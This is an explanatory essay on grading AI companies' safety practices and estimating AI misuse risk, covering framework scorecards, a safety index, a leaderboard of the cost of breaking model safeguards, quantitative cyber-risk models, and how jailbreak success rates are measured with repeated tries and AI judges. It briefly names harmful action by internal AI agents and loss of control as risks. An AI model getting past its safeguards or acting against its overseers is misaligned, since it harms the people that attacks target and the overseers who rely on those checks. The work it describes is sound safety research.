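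The researchers set the weights without estimating how much each practice reduces expected loss. Explaining why the framework leaves out certain kinds of risk is worth 5% of the total score, while proving that safeguards against misuse are strong enough is worth 1.75%. The difference may be defensible, since an overlooked danger could be disastrous and other criteria also reward evidence about safeguards.

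Scoring weights that were perfect for one company would still be wrong for another. A better framework prevents less harm at a company whose models can do little damage than at one whose models can break into well-defended networks, but both companies would gain the same number of points.

The scores also don't measure much of what safety spending achieves. The invented company with four AI risks could spend $1m on B (cyber misuse) and cut its expected loss by $12m, but its score would stay the same if its written framework didn't change. It could then raise its score almost for free by changing "may" to "will" in the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch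 a dangerous model.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. These are some of the grades from the latest edition, published in July 2026:

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
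|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk identification | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling advanced AI | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of whistleblowing policy | B | C | C- | F |
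| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall | 37 | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

Seven experts on AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed the evidence. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

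The reviewers used fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. But the equal weighting of domains, like SaferAI's weights, isn't based on estimates of risk. Some indicators are also only loosely connected to risk, so a company could improve on them without making any model safer. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

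The order of the top three companies hardly depends on the domain weights, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The weights matter more for lower-ranked companies. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, rank above xAI overall, but xAI would rank above both if only risk assessment and safety frameworks counted.

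The institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish a measure of how much the reviewers disagreed, but their comments show that they sometimes did. On governance at the lowest-scoring companies, for example, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported.

Without the spread of reviewers' grades, readers can't tell which gaps are meaningful. Z.ai is fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, although Alibaba's letter grade is the same or higher in every domain. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had raised Alibaba's grade from C- to C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.013 (0.3 ÷ 4 reviewers ÷ 6 domains), which could have reversed the order.

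### A percentage, a letter and a place

| Company | Framework score | Place among 12 | Index score (maximum 4.3) | Index letter | Place among 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.66 | C+ | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.28 | C | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 4 | 1.32 | D+ | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 5 | 2.01 | C | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 8 | 0.65 | F | 7 |

Anthropic comes first in both schemes, but its framework earned about a third of the available marks, and the index's reviewers gave the company a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, interpreted its first place in the index to mean that it was the safest AI company in the world. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how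 safely any model performs in use.

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the standard behind it. Anthropic's 2.66 is 62% of the index's maximum, nearly twice its framework score. In an earlier assessment of companies' safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. The two companies later scored 20% and 21% on SaferAI's criteria. The lower scores don't show that their policies got worse, because the graders assessed different documents against different criteria.

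Letter grades impose sharp cutoffs on numerical scores. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the index's scorecard, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the text of the same document lists it as a C+. Google DeepMind also has a C, though its score is 0.27 lower.

A change in rank can be even more misleading. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest index, and its grade improved from D to D+. But Meta would have reached fourth without improving, because xAI and Z.ai fell. A D requires a score of at least 1.0, and every company now below Meta scores less than that. Some of the changes may also come from the grading, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

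### Public pressure and the companies' case

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, creating reputational pressure to balance the commercial pressure they face. Stelling and colleagues have similar aims. They also want to suggest specific improvements to companies, and to show that a practice is feasible by pointing to a competitor that has already adopted it.

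These aims don't require a score that measures risk. A company that learns it has no internal audit can set one up, regardless of how much weight the criterion has. Graders can also expose broken or weakened promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the index's finding that companies had weakened key commitments, which no letter grade shows by itself.

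The simplest answer companies and their defenders give to this kind of grading is that a company may do more internally than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but reply that they chose practices they believe companies should document publicly. Detailed promises can create legal liability, which the researchers consider part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

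Another objection is that firm commitments made too early can distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued this when the company removed its promise to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after SaferAI had graded the previous version. The objection has some merit, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best. The researchers reply that flexible wording suits a document for internal learning but gives outsiders little to check.

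The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. But scoring companies relative to their competitors could lead each one to lower its standards because the others have. Better scoring can't solve that problem, which may require companies or governments to coordinate.

A company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying commitments that other AI companies have already made. This is a good reply to another possible objection, that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of aviation. It is weaker evidence of what companies can carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers consider the leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they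 face less pressure to act on them.

### Grading safeguards by the cost of breaking them

Some graders test the safeguards directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

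The cost of breaking a model's safeguards changes only when the safeguards or the attacks on them change, so a company can't raise it by rewriting its framework. It doesn't measure expected loss, which also depends on how many people would try and how much harm the model could help them do.

An attacker can also use whichever of the four models is easiest to break. If all four could give about the same help, fixing only Grok or only Gemini would achieve little while the other still cost less than $300 to break.

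## Numerical estimates of AI risk and of what safeguards add

Some researchers are trying to estimate the expected loss from AI directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method whose result is a yearly loss. The researchers work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that also grades companies' safety frameworks.

### From a hacking test to a yearly loss

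The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, the categories allow 560 combinations, from which the researchers keep a small number that are plausible, resemble past attacks or seem likely to change most because of AI.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly loss. The chance of success is usually itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several stages in turn. The experts estimate the chance of completing each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before.

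In the third step, the researchers use historical records and case studies to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities sent to one specialist, along with the reasons for them, and the specialist objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose evidence about what AI models can do, in practice benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The fifth is to turn a benchmark result into a new value for each factor. Experts imagine that a particular task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given stage of the attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, anyone can test it on the benchmark and look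 up the matching estimates.

The sixth step combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, the run reflects that pessimism in all of those factors.

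### Nine experts and five invented ones

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors with five tasks each. Each estimate had a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by skilled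 forecasters, and then answered again.

The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates for the other eight scenarios, answering as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The team also had Claude estimate the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. If Claude's estimates were also too low in the other scenarios, eight of the nine results are underestimates.

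The human answers are not a very reliable standard either. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, regardless of difficulty. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average had reason to doubt themselves, so they should arguably have given wider ranges. Some did, but others hardly adjusted their ranges (the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range ran from 0.08 to 0.8).

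### What the cyber estimates found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected loss. The best results at that time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimated risk was much higher for an AI model that could reliably solve every task on both benchmarks. Given what GPT-6 Astra can do, this higher estimate is probably now the more relevant one.

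In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others mainly from AI raising their chance of success or the damage they did. A company therefore can't assume that one kind of safeguard will work best against every kind of cyberattack.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the 2025 AI models appeared to lower the expected loss. Claude's stated reason was that the tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the drop came from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the researchers calculate an average with this formula:

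- average = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) / 6

Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it started from, which lowered the estimated risk without any change in the attacks. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $10m but could be anywhere from $5m to $100m. The average is about $24m. If the most likely value stays the same but the range narrows to between $5m and $15m, the average falls to $10m.

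Extreme outcomes also matter a great deal in the human estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the average loss was higher than three quarters of the simulated losses because a minority of them were very large. In most scenarios, the ranges also widened as the assumed AI model became more capable.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results can help to decide which risks deserve attention first. The published estimates don't show how much a company's spending on safeguards would reduce risk, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model. Murray and colleagues say they could multiply the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is what a company would be paying to reduce. They left this factor out because determined attackers could already get past the safeguards.

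### Broad bands instead of exact probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft but aim for breadth more than detail. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone were as strong as it could plausibly get. They then trace the steps from the ability to the harm, or from the harm back to its possible causes.

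Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in a broad likelihood band. They must also record their evidence and assumptions. The researchers argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would give a false impression of precision.

This is a good way to search for dangers that a company has overlooked, which a detailed study of nine cyberattacks can't do. But its broad bands have the same weakness as a risk matrix when used to divide a budget. Assessors also settle disagreements by selecting the highest reasonable estimate, which favours caution. If the best estimate for each of two risks is $50m a year, but reasonable estimates go up to $60m for one and $200m for the other, using the highest figure makes the less understood risk look more than three times as large. That may be sensible when deciding whether to release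 an AI model, but it could misdirect spending.

Murray and colleagues would ideally compare a single number for total risk with a limit, but their scenarios cover too little to provide one. Wisakanto and colleagues think a single number for a whole AI system hides important differences between its risks, so their method lets assessors group the scenarios into categories.

### Pricing safeguards with a chain of probabilities

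Such an estimate can guide spending once the missing safeguard factor is added. The next table adds it for risk B, cyber misuse, from the example of four AI risks. All the numbers are made up.

| Link in the chain | Now | After spending $1m on it | Relative cut | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to misuse the AI model | 100 a year | | | |
| Chance of getting past its refusals and filter | 10% | 7% | 30% | $12m |
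| Chance that account monitoring misses the attempt | 40% | 30% | 25% | $10m |
| Chance that the target's own defences fail | 5% | 4% | 20% | $8m |
| Loss from a successful attack | $200m | | | |

At present, 100 × 10% × 40% × 5% gives 0.2 successful attacks a year. At $200m each, the expected annual loss is $40m, as before. The better filter is the best purchase, even though it lowers the filter's failure rate by only three percentage points, while the monitoring upgrade lowers the monitoring failure rate by ten. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the benefit depends on the relative reduction in a failure rate.

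The two upgrades together remove less than the sum of what each would remove alone. Improving the filter lowers the expected loss to $28m, so the monitoring upgrade would then remove a quarter of that, or $7m, instead of $10m. Spending the second million on C (theft of model weights) would be slightly better, since it removes $8m. These figures also assume that the filter and the monitoring don't miss the same attempts.

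Now suppose that nobody knows whether there will be 10 serious attempts a year or 1,000. The filter could then be worth anything from $1.2m to $120m, the monitoring upgrade from $1m to $100m, and help for the targets from $0.8m to $80m. The filter is still the best of the three purchases, because the number of attempts multiplies all three benefits equally. A chart of the ranges could hide this, because they overlap almost completely. Someone running a simulation should therefore compare the purchases within each run, instead of comparing their separate ranges.

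The uncertainty still matters for other decisions. If there were only 10 attempts a year, helping the targets would not repay its cost, and the $8m available from C would be better than any of the three.

Uncertainty about a single safeguard, by contrast, can change the ranking. If the new filter could let through anything from 5% to 9% of attempts, it would remove $20m of expected loss at best and $4m at worst. The monitoring upgrade removes $10m, so either could rank first, even though the filter's range is far narrower than the one for the number of attempts.

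### When to measure before buying

The value of information is how much someone can expect a decision to improve if they learn something first. For simplicity, suppose the filter is equally likely to remove $20m or $4m, and the monitoring upgrade is certain to remove $10m. A company that has to choose now should buy the filter, which removes $12m on average.

If a trial could reveal the filter's true effect, the company would buy the filter after a good result and the monitoring upgrade after a bad one. It would remove $20m of expected loss half the time and $10m the other half, an average of $15m. The trial would therefore reduce expected loss by a further $3m.

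The trial also uses money that the company could have spent on safety. If each dollar spent on safety removes about $10 of expected loss, a $200,000 trial gives up about $2m of risk reduction. The trial is still worth running at that price, but not at $400,000.

A less reliable trial is worth less. If its result is wrong one time in five, the filter removes $16.8m on average after a good result. After a bad result it would remove only $7.2m, so the company buys the monitoring upgrade instead, which removes $10m. The average across the two results is $13.4m, which makes the trial worth $1.4m, and even a price of $200,000 is too high.

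Knowing the true number of attempts would not help a company choose among the three safeguards for B, since it would make the same choice regardless. This conflicts with part of the advice in Murray and colleagues, who suggest concentrating research on the factors that contribute most to the uncertainty about total risk, or on which experts disagree most. They expect this to favour quantities, such as the number of attackers. That advice suits someone deciding whether the total risk is acceptable, but someone dividing a budget should first ask which measurement could change the best purchase, and will often learn more by testing the safeguards.

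### What a failure rate in testing means

The 10% failure rate in the chain would have to come from tests in which people or AI systems try to get harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Two rates are comparable only if they describe the same kind of thing and each test measures it accurately.

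Tests often differ in the number of tries they allow, as OpenAI's and Gray Swan's did for prompt injection. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% came from a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new medical treatment by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three.

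Even filters with the same failure rate on a single try can carry very different risks. Suppose one filter always fails on 1% of harmful requests and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on any harmful request. Both fail 1% of the time. After 392 tries at each request, the first will have failed at least once on 1% of requests and the second on about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in an experiment with two older AI models. Under most settings, the average failure rate for one try stayed near 20%, but the rate for 49 tries rose as the failures spread across more requests.

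The requests in a test may be a poor sample of what the company wants to prevent. One test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined had 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A high failure rate on such a test may mean that an AI model is answering reasonable questions.

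Errors in grading can create a difference where none exists. Testers usually have another AI model judge whether each answer is harmful. The rate they can expect to measure is:

- measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two AI systems that each produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. It might catch 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of its harmless ones, but catch 90% and wrongly flag 30% for the second. The measured rates of harmful answers would then be 46% and 60%, although the two systems are equally safe.

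False alarms distort the measured rate of harmful answers more as safeguards get better. Suppose 0.5% of answers are truly harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of harmless answers. The measured rate is 2.44%. If the company buys a safeguard that halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to 2.22%. A manager would see a 9% improvement instead of 50% and might cancel a very good purchase.

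Testers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts to estimate both error rates. They need to do this separately for each AI model, because a judge may misclassify one model's style of refusal more often than another's. Without such checks, a 5% failure rate from one company and a 10% rate from another are weak evidence of whose safeguards are better.

A company deciding whether to buy a new filter has an easier task than someone comparing companies, because it can test its current filter and the proposed one with the same requests, number of tries and judge. If the test is harder than real use, both failure rates may be too high, but the relative reduction could still be about right. The main danger is that the new filter may stop the test's attackers better than it stops real ones.

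### The case against precise numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and discusses the main objections to these estimates. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it, so much of the criticism comes from people who build such models.

Workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models are worth having while the data are so poor. Extra detail can make results look more accurate while making them depend on more guesses. It also adds correlations that have to be estimated. Five factors have ten possible pairwise correlations, and ten factors have 45. Most current risk models assume that there are none, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others.

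Assessors can partly address this problem by using fewer factors and publishing ranges instead of single figures. Murray and colleagues also argue that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that never appears in the records, that would be strong evidence against the model, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is almost impossible to prove wrong.

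Risk estimates can also be wrong but still useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models could give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank the possible interventions in the same order. The invented chain shows how this can happen, though only for safeguards against the same risk.

### No record to check against

Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have never happened, so nobody can check a complete estimate of their probability against results. Waiting for those results would defeat the estimate's purpose. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, incident databases rarely record whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out how often they would succeed without it.

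Agreement among estimators can't replace a track record, because human experts may all make the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity when AI models help estimate the dangers of AI models.

But researchers can check parts of an estimate. They can publish a prediction before running an experiment in which some people have an AI model's help and others don't, as Murray and colleagues hope to do. The absence of biological attacks in recent years also puts an upper limit on how common they can be. A filter's failure rate is easier to measure than the number of people who would try to get past it, and in a chain like the one for B, the failure rate matters more for choosing between safeguards.

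### Attackers who adapt

Most of these risk models describe one moment, with a fixed attacker and a fixed defence. Real attackers change their methods when a safeguard improves, and defenders respond to new attacks. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Their estimates would therefore be too high wherever defenders keep up.

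Modelling these reactions requires even more guesses. The alternative is to update a simple risk model often, but workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to do so. For a spending decision, one rough adjustment may be enough. If a third of the attackers stopped by the better filter would do the same damage with another company's AI model, the filter removes $8m of expected loss instead of $12m. If the attackers stopped by the monitoring upgrade are equally able to switch, the upgrade would lose the same share of its value, and the two safeguards would keep the same ranking.

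### Harms that don't fit into one number

The cyber estimates count only economic damage in dollars, although cyberattacks can also cause distress and deaths. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for more diffuse harms, such as disruption to the job market. They recommend estimating extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to include them when giving an average.

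A company can report deaths, financial losses and other harms separately, much as Wisakanto and colleagues define severity along several dimensions. It still has to weigh these harms to decide what to buy, but it can show how the best choice changes under different values.

Harms that nobody has modelled are a bigger problem. Any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so Jackson and colleagues describe many current estimates as lower limits on the risk. They think lower limits may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe. Lower limits are good enough for choosing between safeguards only if the estimates leave out a similar share of each risk. Cyberattacks have historical data and well-developed categories, while loss of control over AI has no comparable history. If the company in the example had a detailed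 estimate for B and none for D (harmful action by internal AI agents), its managers would in effect be treating D's expected loss as zero, so even a very rough range for D would be better.
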